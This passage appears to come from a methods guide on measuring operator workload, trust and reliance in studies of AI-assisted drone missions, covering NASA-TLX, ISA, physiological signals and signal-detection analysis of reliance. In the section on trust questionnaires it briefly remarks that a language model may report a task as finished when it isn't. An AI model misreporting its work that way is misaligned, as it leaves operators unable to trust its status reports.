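The Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) is another one-question scale. The operator gives a rating, usually from 1 to 5, at regular intervals during the mission, which is useful when workload rises and falls. Suppose an operator rates workload every two minutes for ten minutes. They rate plotting waypoints 3 every time. They rate the AI mission 1, 1, 5, 1 and 1, giving the 5 when the AI sends the wrong drone home in the sixth minute and they have to correct the mistake. The AI mission has a lower average than plotting waypoints (1.8 against 3) but a higher peak (5 against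 3). A questionnaire at the end could not separate the average from the peak. Research summarised by Babaei and colleagues suggests that end-of-task ratings reflect the peak, the average and the total amount of work, in unknown proportions.

ISA's drawback is that it interrupts the operator. A prompt may draw attention away from the map just as a drone goes astray, and a very busy operator may not answer. Ratings will then be missing from the hardest moments, which makes the mission look easier than it was. Researchers should prompt at the same times in every condition and report how many prompts went unanswered.

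Ridgway, Shattock and Hare (2018), in *Beyond Bedford; Development of a Two-Dimensional Pilot Workload Rating Scale*, concluded that no existing scale, including NASA-TLX and ISA, was enough on its own for flight tests. They set out to design one that would record the pilot's peak workload and how long it lasted.

NASA-TLX takes little more time than one question. Hart and Staveland's participants gave the six ratings in less than a minute and made the 15 choices in no more than two minutes. In the same study, single ratings of overall workload varied a lot between people doing the same task, often with a standard deviation of half the average. This variation matters less when each operator tries both conditions. For a short drone mission with a planted error, a good combination is ISA every two minutes and the six NASA-TLX ratings at the end. If the participants are licensed pilots and the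 researchers want to know whether they could take on more work, Bedford can replace NASA-TLX.

### What the numbers can bear

An operator who rates one mission 60 and another 40 found the first more demanding. It is less clear whether the difference between 60 and 40 is the same size as the difference between 40 and 20. If it is, the ratings form an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. If the ratings only rank the missions, they form an ordinal scale, like places in a race.

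Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, tested what kind of measurement scale NASA-TLX uses. They concluded that researchers can usually treat the six ratings as interval data for a group of people, but only as ordinal data for one person. They also concluded that the weighted and raw methods of combining the ratings are both mathematically meaningless, and recommended analysing the six scales separately.

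Averaging ratings from different scales can mislead if the ratings show only order. Suppose an operator rates plotting waypoints 70 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and rates the AI condition 50 and 45. The averages are 50 and 47.5, so the AI condition seems slightly less demanding. Changing its frustration rating from 45 to 60 keeps the order on each scale the same, because 60 is still higher than 30. But the AI condition's average rises to 55, so it now seems more demanding.

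Analysing six scales separately makes false alarms more likely. If the AI makes no difference and the six ratings are unrelated, six tests that each have a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo note that researchers then need to correct for this, which makes real effects harder to find, especially with seven participants. A buyer choosing between two systems will also want to know which has the lower workload overall. A sensible compromise is to choose one overall score in advance, report the six scales beside it, and treat the overall score with caution if the scales move in opposite directions, as in the example above, where mental demand fell while frustration rose.

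The layout of the form also affects the ratings. Taylor found that the response format and the way researchers round the answers both changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format may affect which results are significant. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, warns that studies have no common standard for either and that the results may be biased. Rounding to the nearest 5 turns marks of 62 and 63 into 60 and 65, so a one-point difference becomes five. Hart and Staveland found that ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than ratings on paper, but the pattern across tasks was almost the same. Researchers who use the same form in both conditions can therefore still compare the two, although comparing their scores with another study's is riskier.

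### The trouble with the weights

Virtanen and colleagues object to the 15 choices. The participant must pick one scale from every pair, even if both mattered equally. Anyone who chooses consistently, without preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A, ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are 33%, 27%, 20%, 13%, 7% and 0% of the total, and the participant decides only which scale gets which share.

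When participants weight six workload scales by choosing the more important one in each pair, no scale can count for more than a third of the score, and the least important one usually gets no weight. If five scales matter equally and the sixth matters slightly less, a participant who chooses accurately gives the sixth no weight.

Virtanen and colleagues suggest two alternatives. In the simpler one, called Swing, the participant gives the most important scale 100 points and each other scale anything from 0 to 100, with ties allowed. Each scale's share is its points divided by the total. When Mansikka and Virtanen used Swing with 20 fighter pilots, the share for mental demand ranged from 14% to 49%, so at least one pilot gave it a much larger share than the original method allows. No pilot gave any scale a share of zero.

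Dropping the weights avoids the forced spread but treats the six scales as equally important. Virtanen and colleagues think this is justified only when researchers already know the scales matter about equally. In a drone study where everyone sits at a screen, physical demand will nearly always be low and pull the raw score down.

Babaei and colleagues point to research showing that the weights in the NASA-TLX questionnaire add little, and they describe the raw version, which omits them, as the recommended one. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo want to keep the weights because they show which parts of a task mattered to each person. They had people fill in the form about a chart-reading task and then rate the workload of filling it in. The median time was 156 seconds with the weights and 81 without, and median frustration was 70 with them and 40 without. These figures are rough, because only seven people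 used the weighted version and ten the raw one. The 15 choices that produce the weights are worth including only if the researchers plan to use the answers. For most small drone studies, the raw score and the six separate ratings are enough.

### A test with 98 people

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether NASA-TLX detects a change in difficulty. They recruited 100 people online and analysed answers from 98, because a storage error spoiled the data from the other two. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the bar when the right group was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second for some participants and half a second for the others. The researchers intended the faster version to be much harder.

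Participants typed twice at the same speed, once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one. After each round of typing, they filled in the raw version of NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), which has 17 questions about specific demands such as short-term memory and hand movement.

The faster version made people less efficient. They needed about 11.8 steps of the lights to type each character, compared with 5.6 in the slower version. But neither questionnaire showed a significant difference in workload. The average NASA-TLX score was 48 for the faster version and 52 for the slower one, a small difference in the opposite direction from what was expected. The MRQ averages were 1.56 and 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

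The results on reliability were better. The answers within each questionnaire were consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and which researchers usually want above 0.7, was 0.74 for NASA-TLX and 0.81 for the MRQ. The memory task also had no detectable effect on the typing ratings, with NASA-TLX averaging 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one. This is reassuring if it means that people can rate one task without the previous one affecting them, but Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire may simply not have responded to difficulty.

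Scores on the two questionnaires were only weakly correlated (0.23, where 1 would mean that they ranked everyone identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated). Babaei and colleagues conclude that the two may measure different things. They also advise against using NASA-TLX to predict performance, because lower scores were only weakly associated with faster typing (a correlation of −0.23).

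The sensitivity result is weaker evidence against NASA-TLX than it looks, because the "hard" version may not have been much more demanding overall. Participants in that version needed twice as many steps but completed each one in half the time. Going by the averages, a character took about 5.6 seconds in the easy version and 5.9 seconds in the hard one, so both groups typed roughly two words a minute. Waiting for the slow lights in the easy version may also have been frustrating.

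The experiment also compared different people, each of whom saw only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues note that this makes the scales less sensitive. An operator who plots waypoints and then uses the AI can compare the two directly. Even so, if 98 people showed no clear difference on a task whose difficulty was deliberately changed, a similar result from seven operators doesn't show that the AI left their workload unchanged.

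### The practical record and shorter forms

The main argument for NASA-TLX is that it has usually worked. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies in fields that included aviation, driving, medicine and the remote control of vehicles, and described the questionnaire as reliably sensitive to the differences that experimenters cared about. Hart also found 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick".

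Hart co-designed the NASA-TLX, and the 550 studies Hart reviewed were not a random sample. Hart also acknowledges that when ratings don't differ, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a difference or the workload was the same. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (2014) suggests that the questionnaire is popular because researchers choose what other researchers already use, and reports no sign that anyone was steadily improving it.

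The original tests of the TLX were better than some critics suggest. The 1988 chapter reports that when participants rated the same tasks again four weeks later, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*, an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, gives the TLX 38% on a checklist of good practice, partly because no measure of reliability was found. But the entry assesses a 1986 document by Hart, not the 1988 chapter.

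Researchers also disagree about whether the six scales measure one thing. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, cited earlier analyses suggesting that they may not, and tried replacing the frustration and performance scales with new questions. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and found that the scales were related but somewhat independent. Hart sees the overlap as a sign that the scales all measure parts of the same thing.

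If the scales overlap, researchers may not need all six. Mansikka and Virtanen analysed ratings by 20 experienced F/A-18 pilots from 711 simulated combat missions. When they left out physical demand, the missions ranked almost exactly as they did on the full raw score, with a correlation of 0.98. Mental demand, temporal demand and frustration alone gave a correlation of 0.83. They recommend these three scales when time is short, and all but physical demand when researchers need more detail.

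Dropping physical demand is reasonable for an operator at a screen. The evidence for cutting the form to three scales is weaker, because those three ratings are also part of the full score, which guarantees some agreement. The pilots also did similar missions in the same simulator, so the study can't show whether a short form would detect a difference between two ways of controlling drones. In the imaginary example above, temporal demand fell by half while effort fell by less than a quarter, so the result depended heavily on which three scales were chosen.

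A short form of the questionnaire can rank missions well and still give a different score from the full form. The pilots' average ratings were 52 for mental demand, 14 for physical demand, 49 for temporal demand, 47 for performance, 55 for frustration and 41 for effort. The average of all six is about 43. Without physical demand it is 49, and with only the three recommended scales it is 52. These scores differ even though the pilots' workload is the same, so researchers should not compare a short-form score with a full one.

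### What counts as a high score

Two large reviews give a rough idea of typical scores. Grier's *How High is High?* (2015) analyzed 1,173 scores from 237 papers and found a range from about 6 to 88.5, according to Babaei and colleagues. In 2021 Hertzum reviewed 556 papers and found an average of 42, with scores spread evenly on either side. The average varied with the field, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

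A score of 45 in a drone study is therefore ordinary, but we can infer little from that about whether the mission was safe or comfortable. Hart thinks researchers are a long way from identifying a "redline", a score above which workload is too high in any job. Reference values are more useful for spotting a floor effect. In two of the samples Grier collected, people who did nothing but wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8 on average, so an average of 18 for plotting waypoints would be close to the practical minimum.

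The scores for waiting also show that 0 on the form does not mean no workload in any useful sense, which undermines claims about percentage changes. Suppose the average score fell from 70 to 40 with the AI, and researchers report that it cut workload by 43%. If the same line on the form had been numbered from 1 to 7, the same marks would be 5.2 and 3.4, a fall of 35%. Measured from the 12 points that some people give to waiting, the fall is 52%. If the researchers had asked how easy the mission was, the scores would have risen from 30 to 60, and they could have reported that the AI made the job twice as easy.

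Percentage changes in workload ratings have the same problem as percentage changes in temperature. A drop from 20°C to 10°C is 50% in Celsius and about 26% in Fahrenheit, and neither percentage has a physical meaning. Hart and Staveland wrote that their ratings were not a ratio scale, the kind of scale, like weight or distance, where percentages make sense. They weren't sure the ratings were even an interval scale.

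Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that the relationship between workload and ratings is S-shaped. A 30-point fall near the middle of the scale may therefore not represent the same change in workload as a 30-point fall near the top.

A better report would give both averages, state that they are raw scores on the six standard scales from 0 to 100, and add how many operators rated their workload lower with the AI. "The average fell from 70 to 40, and six of seven operators reported a lower workload with the AI" is less striking than "workload fell by 43%", but it doesn't depend on where the scale starts.

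## Checking workload ratings against performance and body signals

A workload rating needs a second measure to check it against, partly because a single rating given after the mission can hide a short burst of heavy work.

People can also keep their performance steady by trying harder. In *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep*, people who had slept less than seven hours found a task more demanding than others did but did not clearly perform worse. Extra effort could explain this, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not correct that comparison for multiple tests. Pride can instead lower ratings. According to *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, experts may play down their workload if they think admitting to a struggle will have consequences.

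Researchers can check a workload rating against the operator's performance on the mission and on a second task, and against signals from the operator's body.

### Performance on the mission

The drone software already logs much of what researchers need, such as how long planning took, how many houses the drones searched and whether the operator approved a wrong route. These measures cost almost nothing to collect, and buyers care about them directly. But researchers can learn little about workload from them when the mission is easy, because a relaxed operator and a strained one may both find every fire.

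*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* reports two studies that measured both performance and workload ratings. After each seven-second clip of a swarm, participants named the colour of the drone that had vanished and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and swarm size stayed the same or changed by two drones between clips. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16 drones between clips.

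When the swarm shrank slightly, participants generally rated their workload as high as or higher than when it had been the smaller size all along. Ten drones tended to feel harder after a clip with 12 than after another clip with ten. After a small increase, ratings were equal or lower. The researchers call the first effect "workload residue". It began to fade when the swarm changed by four drones and was gone when it changed by eight.

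Small changes in swarm size affected the workload ratings but made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight drones, people became less accurate than they were at a constant size, and when it shrank by eight, they became more accurate, though neither change affected their ratings.

The researchers had predicted that larger jumps would shift workload ratings more. The ratings showed the opposite, but they still counted the prediction as supported, arguing that a large jump "resets" the operator. Participants described big increases as stressful, but the reset explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. Strain that seems to linger from one clip to the next could also come from the way people fill in scales. Someone who has just answered 5 may move only to 4 for an easier clip, even if the strain has already gone. The researchers did not record body signals, which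 might have helped to separate the two explanations.

In a drone mission, a rating taken just after a drone leaves may partly reflect the busier period before the drone left. Researchers who ask for ratings during a mission should wait the same amount of time after each change, in every condition.

### A second task that shows spare capacity

A second task measures how much attention the mission leaves free. Suppose a voice on the radio calls the operator at irregular intervals, and the operator has to press a key each time. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to respond with nothing else to do, 2.4 seconds while plotting waypoints and 1.8 seconds while using the AI. Plotting waypoints adds 0.9 seconds and using the AI adds 0.3, which suggests the AI leaves more attention free. Response times have a true zero, so we can say the added delay fell by two thirds, but that doesn't mean workload fell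 by two thirds.

The second task can distort the comparison. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, treat attention as separate pools, with different ones for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial information, and for understanding and responding. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. A radio question that needs a spoken answer would probably compete more with typing an order to the AI than with placing waypoints on a map. This would make the AI look more demanding than it is, so a simple key press is a safer response.

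Secondary tasks also take attention from the mission, and some operators will neglect the drones to answer quickly. Researchers can limit this by telling everyone that the mission comes first and by choosing a secondary task that real operators already do.

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020), five aerospace students searched for wildfires in a simulator for 30 minutes, starting with three drones and ending with more than six. As a second task within the mission, they also had to look after the drones, for example by sending them back to refuel. The researchers counted the waiting jobs and gave more serious ones more weight, up to six points per drone.

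This count rose through the three ten-minute phases, and so did the students' average workload ratings, from 2.9 to 5.9 and then 7.8. The students gave all three ratings after the mission, so the ratings could not capture the jumps in waiting jobs that most students had at the start of a phase, when new drones arrived. However, the count can rise even if the operator has as much spare attention as before, because six drones can need twice as much maintenance as three.

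Planke and colleagues also counted mouse clicks, which increased from the first phase to the second but not clearly from the second to the third, perhaps because the students were already clicking as fast as they could. A researcher who used clicks to measure workload would have missed the increase in workload between the second and third phases.

### Heart, skin, eyes and brain

Sensors can record throughout a mission without asking the operator anything. The difficulty is that every signal also responds to things other than workload.

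| Signal | Usual change as workload rises | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises | Movement, speaking, excitement |
| Skin conductance (how well the skin carries a small current, which depends on sweat) | Rises | Heat, movement, surprise |
| Pupil size | Widens | Brightness of the room or screen |
| Brain activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) | Theta waves strengthen towards the front of the head and alpha waves weaken at the back | Blinks, movement, heartbeat, electrical interference |

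Pupils may not keep widening as a task gets harder. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a study of people playing the video game Pong in which pupils widened and then narrowed as the difficulty grew, while scores fell steadily. A researcher who looked only at pupils could have mistaken the hardest level for an easier one.

Planke and colleagues recorded their students' brain activity and eye movements. From the brain recordings, they calculated the ratio of theta wave strength to alpha wave strength every five seconds. From the eye movements, they calculated how unpredictably each student's gaze jumped from drone to drone. Each measure was moderately correlated with the number of waiting jobs (0.63 for the brain and 0.65 for the eyes), and an equal mix of the two correlated more strongly (0.73). The mix's correlation for individual students ranged from 0.48 to 0.85.

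These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the phases always ran from easy to hard. Anything that drifts upward over half an hour would also rise with the number of waiting jobs. When the students rested afterwards, the brain measure stayed above its starting level, about as high as in the second phase. The researchers suspect they did not enforce the rest properly, but the measure may also have drifted, or the load may have lingered.

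The equipment also caused problems. The makers had designed the electrode cap to need less gel, but the researchers found they needed gel to get a clear signal. One of the five students moved out of the eye tracker's range, so the researchers lost a fifth of the eye data from the start of the hardest phase.

Body signals are most useful for showing when something happened. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, 18 volunteers, only three of them with relevant expertise, supervised simulated robots in a chemical-plant emergency while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance. Both signals stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task immediately. They rose when a sequence of subtasks failed, for example because a resource was missing, and the volunteer had to ask the language model for another plan.

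The failure and the conversation with the AI came together, so the recordings don't show which one caused the stress. The volunteers could also speak to the AI, and speaking can raise the heart rate. The researchers marked representative events on the curves but did not report how often a failure passed without any rise. That count would have made the pattern much easier to judge.

The paper's overall figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract says the system lowered "physiological stress" by 49%, but the results section gives 49% as the fall in NASA-TLX ratings. The same section reports that the system cut cognitive workload by 11.5% and psychological stress by 11.2%. The 11.5% matches a drop from 2.6 to 2.3, which the text describes as a questionnaire result but a figure caption appears to describe as skin conductance. The volunteers' peak heart rates were lower with the system than under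 manual planning, but the 49% is not reliable evidence of a physical change.

### When ratings and performance disagree

Researchers call it dissociation when one way of working gives better performance but feels harder than another. In their 1984 report, Yeh and Wickens describe an earlier experiment in which people did better on two easy tasks at once than on one hard task, but rated the pair as more demanding. In the same experiment, a display that predicted where a moving cursor would go helped people track it. But they also had to watch the prediction, and they rated the work as harder than their improved tracking would suggest.

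Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, identify three reasons why workload ratings and performance can diverge. People may put in more effort, which improves performance but also raises their ratings. They may have to divide their working memory between several tasks or parts of a display. Two tasks may also compete for the same pool of attention, which harms performance more than it raises ratings, because ratings mostly reflect total effort.

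An AI intermediary can easily produce the second cause. Suppose operators who plot waypoints find six of ten missing people and rate their workload 50, while operators who use the AI find nine and rate it 60. Those using the AI have to follow a chat window as well as the map. A rescue team would probably accept the extra effort for a 20-minute search, but might not for an eight-hour shift.

Later evidence suggests that the measures often fail to agree even when they don't move in opposite directions. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compared NASA-TLX scores with performance in ten cases, each with at least 100 people. People who reported more workload did significantly worse in only four, and the strongest of those correlations was −0.35. Among 150 people supervising a simulated ground robot, the correlation was −0.23 for noticing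 changes, so the ratings accounted for only about 5% of the differences in performance on that task. The correlation for spotting threats was −0.02.

Body signals don't provide a definitive check on workload ratings. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity and eye movements while 150 people worked with simulated ground robots. Several signals changed with the task, and each was reliable, but the researchers could not find a single "workload" that all the signals reflected. They warn against combining signals to judge an individual operator. In *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting*, correlations between skin conductance and workload ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant.

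Most of these correlations compare different people. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that the measures may agree better in within-subject studies, which compare each person with themselves.

### When low workload is a problem

A lower workload rating can mean that the job no longer holds a supervisor's attention, though researchers often treat it as good news for the AI. A meta-analysis summarised in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that as automation took over more of the work, people's workload fell and their routine performance improved, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, comparing higher automation to a taller tree, which falls harder.

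Underload is demand so low that people do the job worse. *Attention and automation* (2010) argues that it can do at least as much harm as overload, and proposes that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little. If so, an operator who has watched a quiet map for 40 minutes has less attention to give when a drone goes off course than one who has been moderately busy. Boredom is a simpler explanation. In *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, just over half of the participants (19) said that easy, repetitive tasks in a strategy game left them bored, drowsy or tired.

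Distracted operators can still perform well. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours while the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of it but, by checking back at regular intervals, scored only 1% lower. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

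Whether a fall in workload is an improvement therefore depends on where it starts and ends. A drop from 65 to 40 on NASA-TLX probably helps the operator. A drop from 30 to 12 puts the operator at about the score some people give to simply waiting, so researchers should check whether the operator still notices mistakes. An error planted near the end of a long mission tests this better than one planted in the first few minutes, when operators are still alert.

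### What a small study can afford

Ideally, researchers would use all three kinds of check. *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) combined brain, heart and eye measurements from 14 airline pilots because each method has drawbacks. The team came from the German Aerospace Center and the German air force's centre for aerospace medicine, and few drone projects have such support. *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a review of 46 studies of people working beside robots, found that more than half used NASA-TLX, five used eye tracking and only one used EEG.

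Cheap workload measures can be as sensitive as expensive ones. In *Beyond performance*, student pilots flew manoeuvres of increasing difficulty. Ratings of mental demand, control movement and heart rate all changed with the small first increase in difficulty, but brain activity and pupil size did not clearly change.

A sensible set of measures for a study of seven or eight drone operators is the six NASA-TLX ratings after each mission, the number of seeded errors caught, and response times to about eight radio calls per mission. The calls need only a loudspeaker and a key, and the software can log the rest. A chest strap for heart rate is a reasonable extra if the researchers want to know which moments were stressful. They should first record each operator's resting heart rate for a few minutes, compare later readings only with that operator's own resting level, and list the events they will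 examine before looking at the data. EEG is rarely worth the setup time in a study this small.

Researchers should also decide in advance which result matters most, because the measures may disagree. Suppose that with the AI, the average workload rating falls from 50 to 35 and operators answer the radio faster, but only two of seven catch the seeded error, while five of seven catch a similar error when plotting waypoints. The AI has made the job easier, but the operators may be supervising it less well, and readers who saw only the rating would miss that.

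## Measuring trust and whether it is deserved

The five operators who missed the seeded error in that example may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have doubted it but been too busy to check. Researchers often try to find out with a trust questionnaire. The answers show how operators feel about the AI, but not whether it deserves their trust or what they do with its proposals.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

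Trustworthiness describes what the AI can do, such as how often it turns an order into the right commands, while trust and reliance describe the operator.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe how people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, how trust shapes what they intend to do, and how they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator who trusts the AI may still plot a two-point route by hand because typing the order would take longer. Lee and See also say that workload and self-confidence influence reliance, so operators who are sure of their own planning may override an AI they consider good. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of distrust.

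In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call relying too much on automation "misuse" and rejecting automation that would have helped "disuse." Lee and See give real cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A drone operator can do both in one mission by approving a wrong route without looking at it and later re-plotting a route that was fine.

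### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Poorly calibrated trust can be too high or too low. If the AI gets 80% of orders right, an operator who expects 98% overtrusts it. An operator who expects 50% shows what Lee and See call distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, and distrust can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an operator tries three versions of the AI, which get 60%, 80% and 95% of orders right, and expects them to get 78%, 80% and 82% right. These expectations are close to the truth on average, but the operator has hardly noticed the difference between a version that fails 40% of the time and one that fails 5% of the time.

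Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The AI might handle nearly every "come home" order correctly but get only seven in ten right when it reassigns waypoints between drones. An operator with high functional specificity approves the first kind of order at a glance and checks the second kind on the map. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the AI's status reports less during the few minutes when the radio link is weak and the reports are out of date.

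Researchers can't measure the calibration, resolution or specificity of trust with one rating at the end of one mission. For calibration, they need to know how accurate the AI was. For resolution, they need to test at least two levels of AI accuracy. For specificity, they need separate ratings for separate functions, or ratings repeated during the mission.

### What the questionnaires ask

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) lists its 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". Asking about deception makes more sense for a language model than for an autopilot, because a language model may report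 a task as finished when it isn't.

Researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings. An operator who rates every distrust statement 2 and every trust statement 6 scores 6.0. If the researchers forget to reverse the distrust ratings, the same answers average 4.3.

The average can also hide what the operator thinks. Suppose an operator has no reason to suspect the AI but has seen too little of it to rely on it, and so rates the five distrust statements 1 and the seven trust statements 3. The score is 4.7, which is above the midpoint of 4, even though the operator doesn't much trust the AI. Reporting the average for each group of statements separately avoids this, and there is statistical support for it. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found that the trust and distrust statements formed two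 related groups instead of one.

Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database gave the questionnaire only 46% on their checklist. The original paper doesn't define trust or report any test of reliability or validity. Its authors tested single words and then turned them into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements.

McGrath and colleagues ran some of the missing tests. They gave 540 people short descriptions of AI systems, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. Some people read that the assistant's last recommendation had worked well, and others that it had left them stuck for six months with poor reception. Average trust was 5.0 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. These results show that scores on the questionnaire are higher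 for a good system than for a bad one. But the participants only read about the systems and reported what they intended to do, which in Lee and See's account is one step short of reliance.

Twelve questions are too many to ask in the middle of a mission, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version covering only how confident people are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. The short version separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full one, but scores from the two are not interchangeable. When the researchers described a good and a bad assistant, average trust differed by 1.6 points on the full questionnaire and 2.6 on the short one. The short version also has no statement about honesty.

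The familiarity statement on the full version correlated only weakly with the others. If an operator's familiarity rating rises from 2 to 6 during a study, their average score rises by a third of a point even if they trust the AI no more than before. This matters if one condition gives people more practice with the system than the other.

Körber's newer questionnaire has 19 items. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reports that it was tested for reliability and validity, though Körber added two items after the analysis. Many researchers use none of these questionnaires. According to McGrath and colleagues, the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) identified 30 trust scales and found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, in many cases just one. Others change the wording of an established scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification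 of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that this can easily invalidate the scale's earlier testing.

### Two reasons to be careful with the score

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the 12-item questionnaire skews answers toward positive ratings. At least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The order of the statements is a likely cause, because all five negative ones come first. Someone who has just denied that the system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may feel obliged to rate it positively afterwards.

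Researchers can easily shuffle the statements for each participant. Bias from the statements' order matters less when operators rate two conditions, because it probably raises both scores. It matters most when researchers collect a trust score only for the AI and then call it high.

Trust ratings may also show which of two systems an operator trusts more without showing by how much. Bolton, Wei and Humphrey raised this doubt in 2020, and Bolton's team has also questioned what kind of scale workload ratings form. A fall from 6 to 5 after the AI's first mistake may reflect a much bigger loss of trust than a later fall from 3 to 2. With seven operators, it is safer to report how many trusted one version more than the other than to rely on the difference between two averages.

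### Three operators with the same trust score

Even a perfectly measured trust score would not show whether trust is well calibrated. Suppose the AI proposes 50 routes, 40 of them right. Three operators each approve or reject every route, and afterwards each rates their trust in the AI 4.5 out of 5. Operator A approves everything. Operator B checks the map first and usually spots a bad route. Operator C approves four routes in five but cannot tell which ones are bad.

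| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Right routes approved, out of 40 | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Wrong routes approved, out of 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, out of 50 | 40 (80%) | 46 (92%) | 34 (68%) |

The rating of 4.5 doesn't show these differences. It also can't be compared with the AI's accuracy of 80%, because the two have different units. The rating is 90% of the maximum of 5, or 87.5% of the way up a scale from 1 to 5, but neither figure means that the operator expects the AI to be right that often.

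Researchers can measure trust in the same units as the AI's performance by asking operators for a forecast, such as "Of the next 50 routes, how many do you think the AI will get right?" If Operator A says 48, Operator B says 41, and the AI gets 40 right, A has overestimated it by eight routes and B by one. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and a small study that measures trust should include it.

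An operator can be well calibrated and still make poor decisions. Operator C approves 80% of routes, which matches the AI's accuracy, but makes the worst decisions of the three. An operator who can't tell good routes from bad ones would do better to approve every route from an AI that is right 80% of the time. To make better decisions than the AI, an operator has to recognize when it is likely to be wrong.

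### Measuring reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as accepting advice when, and only when, it helps. Researchers therefore need two acceptance rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. Operator A accepts every route, right or wrong, while Operator B accepts 95% of the right routes and 20% of the wrong ones.

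Signal detection theory uses the two rates to calculate sensitivity, which is how well the operator tells right proposals from wrong ones, and bias, which is how readily the operator accepts proposals in general. The calculation first converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, written z, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Operator B, 95% becomes 1.64 and 20% becomes −0.84.

- Sensitivity = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong) = 1.64 + 0.84 ≈ 2.5
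- Bias = −½ × [z(acceptance when right) + z(acceptance when wrong)] = −½ × (1.64 − 0.84) = −0.4

A sensitivity of 0 means the operator is guessing, and a negative bias means the operator leans toward accepting. An operator who accepted 80% of right routes and 5% of wrong ones would have the same sensitivity as Operator B but would lean toward rejecting, with a bias of +0.4. With this AI, that operator would decide correctly 83% of the time, compared with B's 92%, because most of the routes are right and each needless rejection counts as a mistake. The more cautious operator might still be better if a single wrong route could send a drone over a crowd.

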